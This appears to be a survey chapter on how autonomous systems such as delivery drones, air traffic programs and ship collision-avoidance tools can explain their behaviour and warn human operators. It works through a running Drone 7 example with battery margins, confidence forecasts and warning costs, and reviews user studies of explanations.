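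Suppose Drone 7 has delivered a package and is flying home. It must land with at least 20% of its charge, and if it can't, it will divert to a backup pad. It flies at 60 mph through the air and uses 2% of its battery each minute. A headwind slows it over the ground but hardly changes the power it uses, so a stronger wind costs charge by making the flight longer:

Minutes to base = 60 × miles left ÷ (60 − headwind)

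Margin = battery now − (2 × minutes to base) − 20

The software takes a reading every two minutes. For simplicity, the wind in this example stays constant between readings.

| Time | Miles left | Battery | Headwind | Minutes to base | Predicted charge on landing | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 6.0 | 40% | 15 mph | 8.0 | 24% | 4 points |
| 2 minutes | 4.5 | 36% | 24 mph | 7.5 | 21% | 1 point |
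| 4 minutes | 3.3 | 32% | 30 mph | 6.6 | 18.8% | −1.2 points |

At four minutes, Drone 7 can no longer reach base with its reserve, so it diverts. The battery reading would not have warned the operator, because 32% looks ample for a drone three miles from home. A warning set to trigger at a wind speed of 30 mph would not have helped either, because the wind has only just reached that speed.

The margin gives an earlier sign. It fell by 3 points in the first two minutes, and at that rate the last point would be gone in 40 seconds. The software could also convert the margin into a wind speed. At two minutes, the drone has 16% of its battery available, enough for eight minutes of flying. To cover 4.5 miles in that time, it must average at least 34 mph over the ground, so it can tolerate a headwind of about 26 mph. The message might read, "Drone 7 will divert to the backup pad if the headwind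 stays above 26 mph. It is now 24 mph and rising." The operator can compare this with a weather report and start clearing the pad.

The same software could track how far the motors are below their temperature limit or how far the drone is from other aircraft. These margins have different units, but the software can rank them by how soon each would run out. If the motors are 20 degrees below their limit and warming by 2 degrees a minute, they will reach it in ten minutes, so the battery warning should come first if the battery margin would run out sooner.

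Gusts would make the estimate fluctuate, so the warning could keep appearing and disappearing, which would be a nuisance. One solution is to issue the warning when the margin drops below 2 points and withdraw it only when the margin rises above 3.

### Comparing expected and perceived behaviour

When several assumptions fail or change at once, the software must identify which of them made the drone depart from what the operator expected. *Automated Self-Explanation of Expected versus Perceived Behavior for Interacting Digital Systems* (Alkhiyami, Martino and Fey, 2026) does this with two models of the same machine. One contains only the states known to an outside controller, and the other also contains the machine's internal states.

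In the main example, the controller of a wind park orders a turbine to operate normally. The controller's model of the turbine has three states: normal operation, reduced speed and shutdown. The turbine's own model has more, including one in which it adjusts its blades. When the wind exceeds a set limit, the turbine adjusts its blades instead of following the order.

To explain this, a program called a solver checks whether all the assumptions can be true while both models end in the same state. If they can, the turbine is doing what the controller expects and there is nothing to explain. If they can't, the solver finds a set of assumptions that conflict. The algorithm then removes one of the turbine's assumptions from this set and checks again, until the conflict disappears. The removed assumptions form the explanation, in this case that the wind is above the limit.

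For Drone 7, the operator's model might contain "going to the shop" and "returning to base". Suppose the operator orders the drone to the shop, but it turns back because it is carrying another package and the headwind is 32 mph. The drone's own list includes the wind speed, the battery level and the rule about returning in strong wind. The explanation leaves out the battery level because it is not involved in the conflict.

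The method can't always identify a single cause. In a second example, a traffic controller orders a vehicle to proceed, but the vehicle stops for a pedestrian. The conflict includes both the pedestrian and the rule that vehicles stop for pedestrians. Removing either one would resolve it, so the algorithm needs an order of preference to choose "pedestrian detected". Someone has to set that order, and a poor choice could produce an explanation that tells Drone 7's operator about the fixed return rule instead of the change in the wind.

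The calculation took 0.22 seconds for a turbine with 10 internal states but 71.52 seconds for one with 31. Adding machines increased the time much less, from 0.07 seconds for one vehicle to 0.60 for ten. The calculation would therefore be manageable for a fleet of ten simple drones, but might not be for a single drone modelled in great detail. Alkhiyami and colleagues consider it infeasible to do these calculations in real time and plan to store explanations for expected problems in advance. Designers could also use such a store for warnings, by looking up which forecast conditions would make a drone disobey an order, but it wouldn't cover problems they hadn't expected.

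### Forecasting the chance of success

No list of assumptions is complete. In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) divide the factors that affect a machine's performance into those its designers considered and those they did not. They regard it as practically impossible to guarantee that every assumption holds in every setting, and propose instead that the machine estimate how well it is likely to do the whole task.

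In their example, a doughnut truck has to reach a customer without meeting a motorcycle gang that steals doughnuts. The truck's software doesn't have the gang's exact location. A supervisor who knows little about the software has to decide whether the truck should set out. The planner gives the truck 1,000 points for arriving safely, and subtracts 1,000 if the gang catches it and 100 for each time step on the road. The software can simulate many trips to estimate how often the result would meet a standard that the supervisor sets.

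The resulting framework, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, has five parts. The right-hand column applies them to Drone 7.

| Factor | Question for Drone 7 |
|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | How likely is it to get home with at least 20% charge? |
| Solver quality | Did the planner have enough computing time to find a good route? |
| Model and data validity | Does the battery model match the real battery? |
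| Alignment with user intent | Do the planner's priorities match the company's? |
| Past experience | How did similar flights go? |

Israelsen and colleagues give detailed calculations only for the first two. The question about the battery model may matter most in unfamiliar conditions, but they leave its calculation to future work.

An outcome assessment can warn earlier than a margin. When Drone 7 started for home, its margin was 4 points and nothing looked wrong. With a forecast of rising wind, the software could have simulated the flight 100 times at different wind speeds. If the drone had kept its reserve in only 62 of those simulations, the operator would have had a reason to prepare the backup pad at once.

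The robot in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) runs 100 simulations before each task. Its software converts the results into a score from −1 to 1 and then into a phrase, such as "good confidence" for scores from 0.25 to 0.75. A phrase is quick to read, but its meaning depends on what counts as success. The software might report "very good confidence" that a drone will reach base but "bad confidence" that it will arrive with at least 20% charge. The message should therefore state the criterion for success, as in "62% chance of landing with at least 20% charge."

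A hundred simulations are also too few to find rare problems. If 1% of flights like this one would fail, there is a 37% chance that all 100 simulated flights succeed.

### Scoring the forecasts

Forecasts are well calibrated if events happen as often as predicted. Of the flights that drones give a 90% chance of success, for example, about nine in ten should succeed. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A score of 0 is perfect, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

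A useless warning system can score well on both calibration and the Brier score. If 1% of flights deviate from normal, a drone that predicts a 99% chance of a normal flight every time is perfectly calibrated, but it never warns anyone. Its Brier score is 0.0099, where 0 is perfect. Testers therefore also need to measure whether the drone predicts a lower chance of a normal flight before the flights that deviate.

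*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* reports that people's trust in a machine rose by about 34% in one round of experiments and 52% in another when its confidence scores tracked its accuracy more closely. These scores also reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, which is better evidence of calibrated trust than the rise in trust alone. By contrast, an earlier study found that displaying an image classifier's own probability for its answer did not increase trust.

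### When conditions are unfamiliar

A simulation's predictions are only as accurate as the model behind them. Suppose Drone 7's software learned in summer that the battery loses 2% a minute, but on a freezing morning it loses 3%. In a steady 15 mph headwind, the eight-minute flight home from six miles out would use 24% of the charge instead of the predicted 16%, and the drone would land with 16% left instead of 24%. More simulations would not help, because they would all use the summer figure, and the drone would report high confidence even though it was going to land with less than its required reserve.

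One safeguard is to keep comparing the model's predictions with what happens. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) use a fast statistical test to make this comparison during the task, and their algorithm carries out a full assessment only when the test detects a mismatch. They tried it on a simulated delivery. Their follow-up, *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (2024), uses a robot's competence to help decide how much autonomy it should have. As the editorial *Variable autonomy for human-robot teaming* explains, the robot can report its new confidence to an operator, who then chooses how much to leave to it.

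After two minutes of the cold flight, Drone 7's model would predict a charge of 36%, but the gauge would read 34%. If the test is sensitive enough to detect a two-point difference, it triggers a new forecast. The drone has six minutes left to fly. If the software still uses a loss of 2% a minute, it predicts a landing with 22% and gives no warning. It also has to correct the rate to 3%, which lowers the prediction to 16%. Detecting that a model is wrong is therefore not enough, and the software may be unable to correct it. In that case, it would be more honest to tell the operator, "Drone 7's battery is draining faster than expected. Landing forecast unreliable."

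The same test could catch a faulty gauge whose reading falls implausibly fast, but it would miss one that always reads ten points too high, because that reading would still fall at the expected rate.

### Whether a warning is worth the operator's attention

The triggers for proactive explanation identify moments when an operator is likely to be surprised, and HAExA's filter removes some messages when there are too many, but neither method compares a particular message's benefits with its drawbacks. In *Explanations for Human-on-the-loop*, Li, Adepu and colleagues (2020) describe an explanation by its content, effect and cost. The cost includes the delay while the operator reads and the chance that the operator then makes a bad decision. They use probabilistic model checking to work out when an explanation would improve the overall result.

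In a simplified version of the comparison for Drone 7, suppose 10% of its diversions to the backup pad are unnecessary, and each of these takes up 20 minutes of ground staff time. The operator intervenes only after receiving a message, and then prevents 80% of the unnecessary diversions but wrongly overrides 1% of the necessary ones. Each wrong override causes a loss equivalent to 100 minutes of staff time. Reading each message takes 15 seconds.

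| Expected cost per diversion, in minutes | Without a message | With a message |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary diversions | 0.10 × 20 = 2.0 | 0.10 × 0.20 × 20 = 0.4 |
| Wrong overrides | 0 | 0.90 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.9 |
| Reading | 0 | 0.25 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.55 |

The message is worth sending. But if the operator is dealing with an emergency on Drone 4, those 15 seconds might do as much harm as a minute's delay at another time. That would raise the total with a message to 2.3, so the software should not send one. It also should not send one if only 5% of diversions were unnecessary, because the total would be 1.0 without a message and 1.4 with one.

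A model checker can extend this comparison over many steps, including what happens if the software waits 30 seconds before sending the message. The calculation is exact, but it depends on uncertain inputs. The 1% rate at which operators wrongly override necessary diversions is an assumption until experimenters measure it, and in this example any rate above 1.5% would reverse the decision.

The best choice also depends on the operator. *Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2020) models how an explanation changes an operator's ability to help, using a news website under attack as its example. An experienced drone operator may gain little from a message that a new operator needs. *Hey! Preparing Humans to do Tasks in Self-adaptive Systems* (2021), by some of the same researchers, studies a notice that prepares people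 for an upcoming task. For Drone 7, this could be a note that the operator may soon have to choose a landing pad.

Models of visual attention can help designers time warnings. The SEEV model, which researchers have used to study aircraft pilots, predicts where people look from four factors: salience, effort, expectancy and value. An operator is more likely to look at Drone 7's panel if it is flashing, is close to where they are already looking, often shows something new, and shows information that matters. Low expectancy makes rare warnings easier to miss, because people seldom check a panel on which nothing ever happens. A designer can compensate by making the warning more salient or placing it near the centre of the screen.

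Bairy and Fränzle, in *Efficiently Explained*, use SEEV to decide when a self-driving car should explain itself to its passengers. They point out that a passenger has to spend mental effort processing an explanation, even a redundant one, but without one may spend effort searching the road for the reason. If an explanation comes too early, later events may push it out of the passenger's memory. Their method models the car and the passenger as players in a game with an element of chance and calculates a strategy that keeps the passenger's workload as low as possible. A drone operator has more to lose than a passenger, so a company would have to account for the harm from a missed problem as well as the operator's mental effort.

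*From Specification Models to Explanation Models* (2022) adds that people differ in attention, knowledge and preferences, and may want to hide some kinds of explanation as they gain experience. An operator who hides battery messages after a year of accurate ones would miss the first false message, so some warnings should probably be impossible to hide.

### Why most warnings may be false

Even a good monitor gives mostly false warnings when the event it looks for is rare. Suppose 1% of flights deviate from normal. The monitor catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the flights that stay normal. In 10,000 flights, the results would be:

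| | Flights | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Deviate from normal | 100 | 90 |
| Stay normal | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 585 |

Only 90 of the 585 warnings (about 15%) are correct. The monitor gives false warnings on a small share of normal flights, but normal flights outnumber deviating ones 99 to 1.

Catching all 100 deviations would hardly change the share of warnings that are right, raising it to about 17%. Cutting false warnings from 5% to 0.5% of normal flights would instead raise it to about 65%.

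Whether 15% accuracy is good enough depends on what the operator does with a warning. If each warning takes 15 seconds to check, the operator spends about 98 seconds for every real deviation the monitor finds, which may be worthwhile. If the operator recalls the drone after every warning, the company abandons 495 deliveries unnecessarily. A low-accuracy warning can therefore justify a quick check but not an automatic recall. Over time, though, operators who find that six warnings in seven are false may stop checking them.

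A second monitor can remove many of the false warnings. If it were as accurate as the first, made independent errors, and examined the 585 flagged flights, it would confirm 81 correct warnings and about 25 false ones. About 77% of the confirmed warnings would then be correct, though the two monitors together would miss 19 deviations instead of 10. Their errors would not be independent if both relied on Drone 7's battery gauge, so the second monitor should measure something else, such as the battery's voltage or the time since takeoff.

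The proportion of correct warnings also changes with the weather. If a storm makes 20% of flights deviate and the monitor's error rates stay the same, about 82% of its warnings will be correct. An operator who has learned on calm days to dismiss warnings would then dismiss mostly correct ones. Beside each warning, the screen could show how often warnings have been correct in similar weather.

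## What operators say they need

Researchers who design explanations usually have to guess what operators would want from them. A few teams have instead shown prototypes to firefighters, air traffic controllers and ship's officers and asked them what they wanted. None of them supervises delivery drones, but all may have to decide whether to let a machine continue with its plan.

### Firefighters and search drones

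DroneResponse is a system that lets emergency crews use several partly autonomous drones at once, for example to search a river for a missing person. *The Next Generation of Human-Drone Partnerships* (Agrawal, Abraham and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers designed the system's screen with the fire department in South Bend, Indiana. Fifteen emergency responders and ten researchers took part in six sessions during 2019. The firefighters, who already flew drones by hand, arranged paper maps and video panels into a layout, then worked through rescue scenarios on a prototype with simulated drones. At each step, the researchers asked them what was happening and what they wanted to be able to do.

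In one scenario, a firefighter asked, "Why is it flying there?" An operator might ask the same about Drone 7. The researchers call this problem "enigmatic autonomy", in which people can't interpret a machine's behaviour because they don't know what it is able and allowed to do. They concluded that the screen should explain each drone's current permissions. For Drone 7, it might show "may swap jobs without approval". An operator who saw this would be less likely to mistake a job swap for a fault, even before the drone gave a reason.

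Many of the firefighters' requests were simpler. When a drone turned back on a low battery, one of them asked where "home" was and suggested marking it on the map. This request would be unlikely to come from a theory of explanation, but without the marker, "returning to base" doesn't tell the operator where the drone is going. The firefighters wanted to see the weather, because they knew wind could force a drone to land, and they asked whether the software could recognise people in infrared images. They wanted alarms about victims in a different colour from other alarms. They found the constantly changing latitude and longitude figures impossible to follow, so the researchers hid these until someone asked for them.

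The firefighters wanted the video to fill the screen as soon as a drone found someone. "When we find a victim we don't care about anything else," one said. The prototype had kept the video small, following standard design advice to stop people from focusing on one thing and missing everything else. The researchers enlarged the video and assigned a second person to watch the drones. A delivery company with one operator for ten drones would have to add staff to do the same.

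*Human-Drone Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Cohorts of Collaborating Drones* (Cleland-Huang and Agrawal, 2020) describes two features that came out of this work. The screen shows conditions likely to affect the drones, such as high wind, and each drone can explain its current strategy on demand. A drone might report that it is flying at 10 metres, lower than normal, because of poor visibility. Giving explanations only on demand keeps the screen clear, but the operator has to notice the odd behaviour before asking about it. In one of the South Bend scenarios, the firefighters noticed a drone fly off the map and then stopped monitoring it, although its status was still on the screen.

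In another scenario, which closely resembled Drone 7's faulty gauge, a drone wrongly returned home for a new battery with more than 80% of its charge left. The published findings describe how the firefighters responded to a real low battery but not how they responded to this mistaken return, which would have been more informative about malfunctions.

The researchers may also have influenced what the firefighters said. Before two of the three main design sessions, they presented cards describing common design errors, including enigmatic autonomy. The firefighters made one design contribution in the session without cards, then five and six in the sessions with them. The cards may have helped the firefighters describe problems they already had, but the firefighters also learned from them which problems to look for. The last session had eight firefighters and the first had two, which could also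 explain part of the increase.

### Other emergency crews and swarm experts

Firefighters who had worked alongside real autonomous drones had similar concerns about too much information. Li, Katsiuba and colleagues (2024), in *Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones*, tested a two-drone system in two firefighting exercises and interviewed people afterwards. The firefighters found visual signals adequate but worried that spoken instructions and screens could overload them. Even so, commanders and firefighters thought information could go to the whole team instead of only to commanders. Commanders would then not have to pass messages on, but everyone would have more to read or hear.

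*Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas et al., 2026) draws on design work with Danish and Spanish emergency services and security staff at a power plant. They wanted drones that could work without constant attention, but whose behaviour they could still understand, limit and override. Merritt and colleagues add that where drones fly every day, people need a summary at shift handover of what the system did, why exceptions occurred and what remains unresolved. Without it, an operator starting a shift would not know that Drone 7's gauge had misread twice that month.

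People who build such systems ask different questions. *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)* (Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn, 2023) surveyed 26 experts in robot swarms, about three quarters of whom were academics or doctoral students. The experts considered a search after a hurricane in which the drones either stopped suddenly or missed some of the casualties. They asked most often about agreement between the drones, such as how many had detected the same casualty, and also about the planned route and the quality of communication. Answers to these questions could help an engineer find the fault, but a firefighter who doesn't know where "home" is needs something more basic. A company that asks only its developers what to explain will probably get a list that suits developers rather than operators.

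### Questions to ask before writing a message

A programmer can't tell what to build from remarks such as "why is it flying there?" *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) offers 17 questions for turning such remarks into requirements. Four of the questions concern explanations. The answers here are for Drone 7.

| Question | Job swap | Return on low battery |
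|---|---|---|
| In what situation must the drone explain itself? | It abandons one package for another | It turns back before delivering |
| Why is an explanation necessary? | The operator expects it to continue to Package 1 | Package 1 needs another drone |
| What information must it include? | The new job, and Drone 3's delivery of Package 1 | The gauge reading, the charge at takeoff and the landing time |
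| When might the operator overrule the drone, and how? | The customer has cancelled Package 2, so the operator assigns a different job | The reading looks wrong, so the operator requests a second one |

The answer to the last question affects the answer to the one before it, because the message needs to include the charge at takeoff only if the operator may have to judge the gauge reading.

Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer say an explanation should include the information the drone had at the time, its decision and the reason for it. An operator who disagrees with the decision can watch the drone more closely or temporarily reduce its autonomy. Developers can make longer-term changes, such as retraining the software that recognises people.

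The right response to a low battery can also depend on the mission. In discussions with the US Navy, the researchers considered a drone that can float and that finds someone who has fallen overboard when no other help is near. The system would disable the drone's automatic return, and when the battery ran out, the drone would land on the water and act as a beacon. A person might still want to turn the automatic return back on. A delivery drone carrying a defibrillator might have a similar reason to stay out, unlike one carrying a meal.

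The researchers tried out the questions on a building fire by answering them themselves, using notes from earlier discussions with firefighters. The list is a useful guide for designers, but it isn't evidence of what operators want, because the researchers had not yet used the questions in live interviews. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang later ran an experiment that tested DroneResponse's explanations on people.

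### Air traffic controllers and good controlling

Unlike the firefighters, who were new to autonomous drones, air traffic controllers already do the job that researchers want software to help with. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), controllers watched two programs, Hawk and Falcon, manage simulated air traffic. Both issue clearances, which are instructions to change an aircraft's height or heading. Hawk follows rules and decides only the next clearance, while Falcon calculates complete plans for an aircraft and the others that affect it.

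After talking to controllers, the researchers decided to show which aircraft each program was taking into account. When a controller selected an aircraft, the screen circled the "relevant" ones, those that limited what the selected aircraft could safely and efficiently do. For Falcon, the screen also showed the planned paths. A list of recent clearances appeared beside the map. The controllers thought aloud as they watched. The findings are preliminary, and the paper doesn't report how many controllers took part.

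The controllers first checked whether the program, Hawk, had identified the right aircraft. Hawk had marked one as relevant because a faster aircraft was catching up with a slower one. The difference in speed was only 12 knots, so the faster aircraft would need five minutes to gain one nautical mile. The controllers called this "basically nothing" and thought Hawk was too cautious. In another case, they couldn't understand why Hawk was still directing an aircraft that could have gone back to its own navigation, and they called this "over controlling".

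An earlier study by Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, helps explain that complaint. They watched British controllers at work and talked with 12 of them. Safety comes first, but controllers also try to give few instructions and get aircraft through quickly. A program can therefore keep every aircraft safely apart and still do the job badly. Procter and colleagues found that controllers might not trust a safe and transparent program if it fell short of their standards.

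The controllers also used the display to judge whether the program was competent, first by what it paid attention to and then by what it did. A clear explanation could therefore lower their trust, sometimes rightly. Suppose Drone 7 takes a detour and reports that it is avoiding Drone 4, which is two miles away and flying in the opposite direction. The operator learns the reason for the detour, and also that the software treats harmless traffic as a danger.

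The operator's map could do the same job by highlighting whatever is affecting Drone 7's route, such as another drone or a patch of strong wind. Too much detail would make the map harder to understand. Controllers liked having Falcon's complete plans, but one said they were "a lot to interpret". They found Hawk easier to follow, although it showed them less.

This approach works only if the operator has enough information to disagree. The controllers could check Hawk's choice against the aircraft on the screen and their speeds, but Drone 7's operator has no similar way to detect a faulty battery gauge.

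Controllers also learn from experience when to trust their tools. One told Procter and Rouncefield that at least half the possible conflicts a warning tool showed were never conflicts, so controllers had to get good at spotting the real ones. Another estimated that a tool was right 90% of the time and had learned where to be careful. Colleagues share such knowledge, which would be useful to delivery operators who supervise different drones each day. But people can learn a tool's weak points only if it behaves consistently enough, and a software update could make what they learned outdated.

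Air traffic control also has formal standards. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), expert instructors assess programs using a simulator course that a regulator has certified for trainee controllers. A delivery company that wanted operators to judge drones this way would first have to define good flying, including how cautious a drone should be when the only downside is a short delay.

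Professional judgement can also include a preference for one's own methods. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn ran simulations with 14 controllers to find out why controllers sometimes rejected their own earlier solutions when they believed a machine had produced them. In simulations with 34 controllers, Hilburn, Cocchioni and Bonelli found that tailoring advice to individual controllers affected how they responded to it and how well they resolved conflicts. When a controller objects to a program's decision, researchers need to find out whether the decision was poor or merely unfamiliar.

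### Ship's officers and alternative routes

Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in "Why This Avoidance Maneuver?", studied a system that helps ship's officers avoid collisions by proposing a change of course or speed. The officer approves the proposal or takes control. The screen compares the proposed route with the original one and with an alternative, such as turning the other way, and gives a contrastive explanation for each comparison.

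Like Sukkerd and colleagues' planner, the software chooses the route with the lowest total cost. To explain its choice, it finds the objective on which the proposed route improves most on the alternative. This simplified example uses invented costs.

| Objective | Cost of proposed route | Cost of alternative | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a collision | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Following the collision regulations | 0 | 3 | 3 |
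| Staying on the planned course | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| Total | 6 | 13 | 7 |

The largest improvement is in avoiding a collision, so the message would include the fact that the proposed route keeps the ship farther from the other vessel, but not that the alternative stays closer to the planned course. Sukkerd and colleagues' template does include the alternative's advantages, which give a supervisor with different priorities a reason to object.

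Four experienced officers each watched videos of four encounters between ships. They could pause and rewind before accepting or declining the proposed route. Afterwards, they rated the explanations from 0 to 10 and answered open questions. They generally found the explanations useful for understanding the system and liked having an alternative for comparison. Three of the four wanted to choose the alternative themselves. One officer thought slowing down was a poor alternative, because ships rarely do so to avoid a collision.

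The officers were less certain that they had enough information to make a decision. Jose and colleagues suggest this may be because the screen lacked the charts, radar tools and camera views that officers normally have. The officers' ratings also suggested that explanations added to their workload and could slow their reactions, though the study measured neither directly. One officer paid little attention to the explanations in a simple encounter because the path on the map was clear enough. Another thought explanations could speed up reactions when several ships were involved. Jose and colleagues therefore suggest providing explanations on demand.

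The officers declined four of the 16 proposals, three of them in one encounter in which two ships were approaching head-on. The officers wanted to contact the other ships and take a route that would break a collision rule. They could not have learned from an explanation of the software's costs whether the other crews would agree. Similarly, Drone 7's operator may need to phone a shop about a blocked pickup stand before deciding what the drone should do.

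The fourth officer accepted the same proposal, and one participant said the comparison had made it easier to accept the route in that encounter. This shows that an explanation can influence a decision, but it doesn't show whether the explanation improved this one, because the study had no group without explanations and did not score the decisions as right or wrong. The software also had perfect information about the other ships' positions, so the officers never had to spot an explanation based on a false reading.

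Jose and colleagues warn that the officers may have liked the explanations partly for their novelty. Such enthusiasm usually fades, so ratings after six months of daily use could be lower. With only four participants, one person's enthusiasm would also strongly affect the average.

### How the requests compare

| | Emergency responders | Air traffic controllers | Ship's officers |
|---|---|---|---|
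| Main question | What may the drone do, and how will conditions affect it? | Has the program noticed the right aircraft and controlled them well? | Is this route better than another one? |
| Useful information | Weather, home location and current permissions | Relevant aircraft and planned paths | Alternative routes and normal navigation tools |
| What they wanted to control | How the system responds when a drone finds someone | Whether to rely on the program's clearances | The choice of alternative, and contact with other ships |
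| Possible excess | Changing coordinates and spoken instructions | Complete plans for many aircraft | Explanations in simple encounters |

People in all three occupations wanted to see the machine's action together with the conditions that affected it, and each group had trouble with some of the extra information. Their main questions differed partly because of their experience. The firefighters had never supervised autonomous drones, so they needed to learn what the drones could do. The controllers and officers could compare a machine's decision with the one they would have made. A new delivery operator may start with the firefighters' questions and later ask questions more like a controller's.

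The studies' methods also explain some of the differences. The ship's officers saw alternative routes, so they could ask to choose between them. The firefighters helped design a screen, so they had more opportunity to ask for icons and alarms. The firefighters might have wanted comparisons too if researchers had shown them two possible search routes.

For Drone 7, these requests suggest a map that marks its base, its planned route and whatever is affecting that route, with a short reason beside it. The operator could open a comparison with another route. Accounts from delivery staff would help show whether this design fits their work.

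### When people prefer the less useful explanation

Interviews and design sessions are good for learning what words operators use, what they consider urgent and what is missing from a screen. They are much less reliable for learning which explanation leads to better decisions.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, asked people to judge whether the fat content of a meal was above a certain level. A simulated AI system gave advice that was sometimes wrong. Sixty-five people saw two kinds of explanation, one listing the ingredients the system had recognised and the other showing four similar meals. Most (63%) preferred the system that listed ingredients, and people also trusted it more. But when the advice was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with ingredient lists and 63% of the time with similar meals. When the advice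 was right, their accuracy did not differ significantly.

A company that chose whichever of these explanations people said they preferred would have picked the one that hid more errors. The same could happen with messages about Drone 7. Operators might prefer a short, definite "battery low" to a message that also gives the charge at takeoff, because nearly all the low-battery messages they see are true and the extra figure slows them down.

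Preferences also depended on what people were doing. In a separate experiment with 183 people, Buçinca and colleagues asked participants to predict the system's answer instead of judging the meal. This time, 62% preferred the system that showed similar meals. Predicting the answer forced people to study the explanation, whereas people judging the meal could largely ignore it, as could an operator watching ten drones.

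Even asking people to think aloud may change how they behave. When 11 other people judged the meals while thinking aloud, eight preferred the explanations with similar meals. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made them consider the explanations more carefully, although with so few people the difference could be due to chance. The air traffic controllers who watched Hawk and Falcon also thought aloud, so they may have examined the circled aircraft more closely than they would on a busy shift.

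People sometimes prefer the explanations that help them perform better, but not always. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) compared explanations in words, decision trees, and maps of the most important inputs. People preferred explanations in words, and performed better with them than with the maps. But those who preferred the maps did not perform best with them, and decision trees led to the fewest consecutive mistakes. Letting operators choose their preferred format may therefore please them without improving their performance.

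People also tend to ask for information they have already needed and lacked. The firefighter asked where home was because a simulated drone was flying there. An operator who has never seen a battery gauge fail has little reason to ask for the charge at takeoff, even though that figure could reveal a faulty gauge.

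## Experiments with simulated delivery drones

An experiment can show whether an explanation changes what people know or do, even if they would never have asked for it. Simulated drones suit such experiments because they cost less than real ones and every participant can face the same low battery or damaged package. Two experiments from 2020 and 2021 tested HAExA, the system that compares a drone's old and new plans and filters its messages. A third, also from 2021, tested COGLE, a system that asks people to choose the better of two drones.

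### Messages or no messages

In *Human-agent Explainability* (2020), Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues showed 27 technology students a simulation of drones delivering packages. Eleven saw only a map, eight also saw every message the drones wrote, and eight saw only messages above a fixed priority. All watched the same flights, starting with a trouble-free delivery. Later flights involved low batteries and damaged or heavy packages, and the last sequence had ten drones and 16 packages.

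The students then answered questions on a scale from 1 to 5. The p-value in this table is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the messages had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Question | Groups compared | Median answers | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was one viewing enough to understand the simulation? | No messages, any messages | 2, 4 | 0.029 |
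| How well do you understand how it works? | No messages, any messages | 3, 4 | 0.018 |
| Was one viewing enough to understand the simulation? | Filtered messages, all messages | 3, 4 | 0.058 |
| Did the last sequence have too many details? | Filtered messages, all messages | 2.5, 3.5 | 0.044 |

The first hypothesis was that explanations improve understanding, and the first two rows support it. The second was that too much detail overwhelms people, and that filtering improves their understanding in that case. Mualla and colleagues call the second hypothesis proven, but the results support only the claim that too much detail overwhelms people. Students who saw every message were, if anything, more likely to think that one viewing had been enough.

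The published statistics show how large that unexpected difference was. Pairing each student who saw all the messages with each who saw filtered ones makes 64 pairs. In 49 of these (77%), counting ties as half, the student who saw all the messages gave the higher answer about one viewing. The same figure for students with messages paired with students without them is 74%. The advantage of unfiltered messages over filtered ones was about as large as the advantage of having messages at all. It fell short of significance partly because the comparison included 16 students instead of 27.

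None of the four results would be significant under a strict correction for multiple tests, which would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125.

The messages also gave facts, not just reasons. One example states that a package is damaged and the drone can't deliver it, and another only states which drone should carry which package. Students without messages got neither these facts nor the explanations. A plain status label such as "Package 4: damaged" might have helped them just as much.

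### Filters and contrasts

In their 2021 experiment, Mualla and colleagues gave all participants explanations and varied how the system selected and worded them. They recruited 90 volunteers through mailing lists and social networks to watch videos online. Thirty saw routine explanations through HAExA's static filter, and another 30 saw them through its adaptive filter, which responds to the number of messages. The last 30 had the adaptive filter and also saw contrastive explanations when a drone changed its plan.

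The busiest video lasted 95 seconds and showed ten drones, 27 packages and nine abnormal situations. Something went wrong about every 11 seconds, which is probably far more often than in a real delivery fleet. Participants couldn't go back to an earlier video. Afterwards, they answered six questions about understanding, again on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the average answers.

| Statement or question, shortened | Static filter | Adaptive filter | Adaptive filter with contrasts |
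|---|---|---|---|
| Ten drones were not too many to follow | 1.67 | 2.33 | 2.63 |
| One viewing was enough | 2.87 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| How well did the simulation help you understand it? | 3.13 | 3.87 | 4.33 |
| How do you rate your understanding? | 3.23 | 3.77 | 4.23 |
| The explanation improved my understanding | 2.83 | 3.70 | 4.20 |
| The last sequence had enough detail | 2.57 | 3.53 | 3.57 |

Mualla and colleagues had four hypotheses, three about understanding and one about trust.

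| Hypothesis | Significant differences | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| An adaptive filter improves understanding more than a static one | Three of six questions | Not firmly accepted |
| An adaptive filter with contrasts improves understanding more than a static filter without them | All six questions | Accepted |
| Adding contrasts to an adaptive filter improves understanding | None of six questions | Rejected |
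| An adaptive filter with contrasts increases trust more than a static filter without them | None of five questions | Rejected |

The accepted hypothesis concerns adaptive filters and contrasts combined, so it doesn't show that contrasts helped. The comparison between the two groups with adaptive filters tests contrasts directly, and it found no significant difference. A fourth group with a static filter and contrasts would have made it easier to separate the effects of the two changes.

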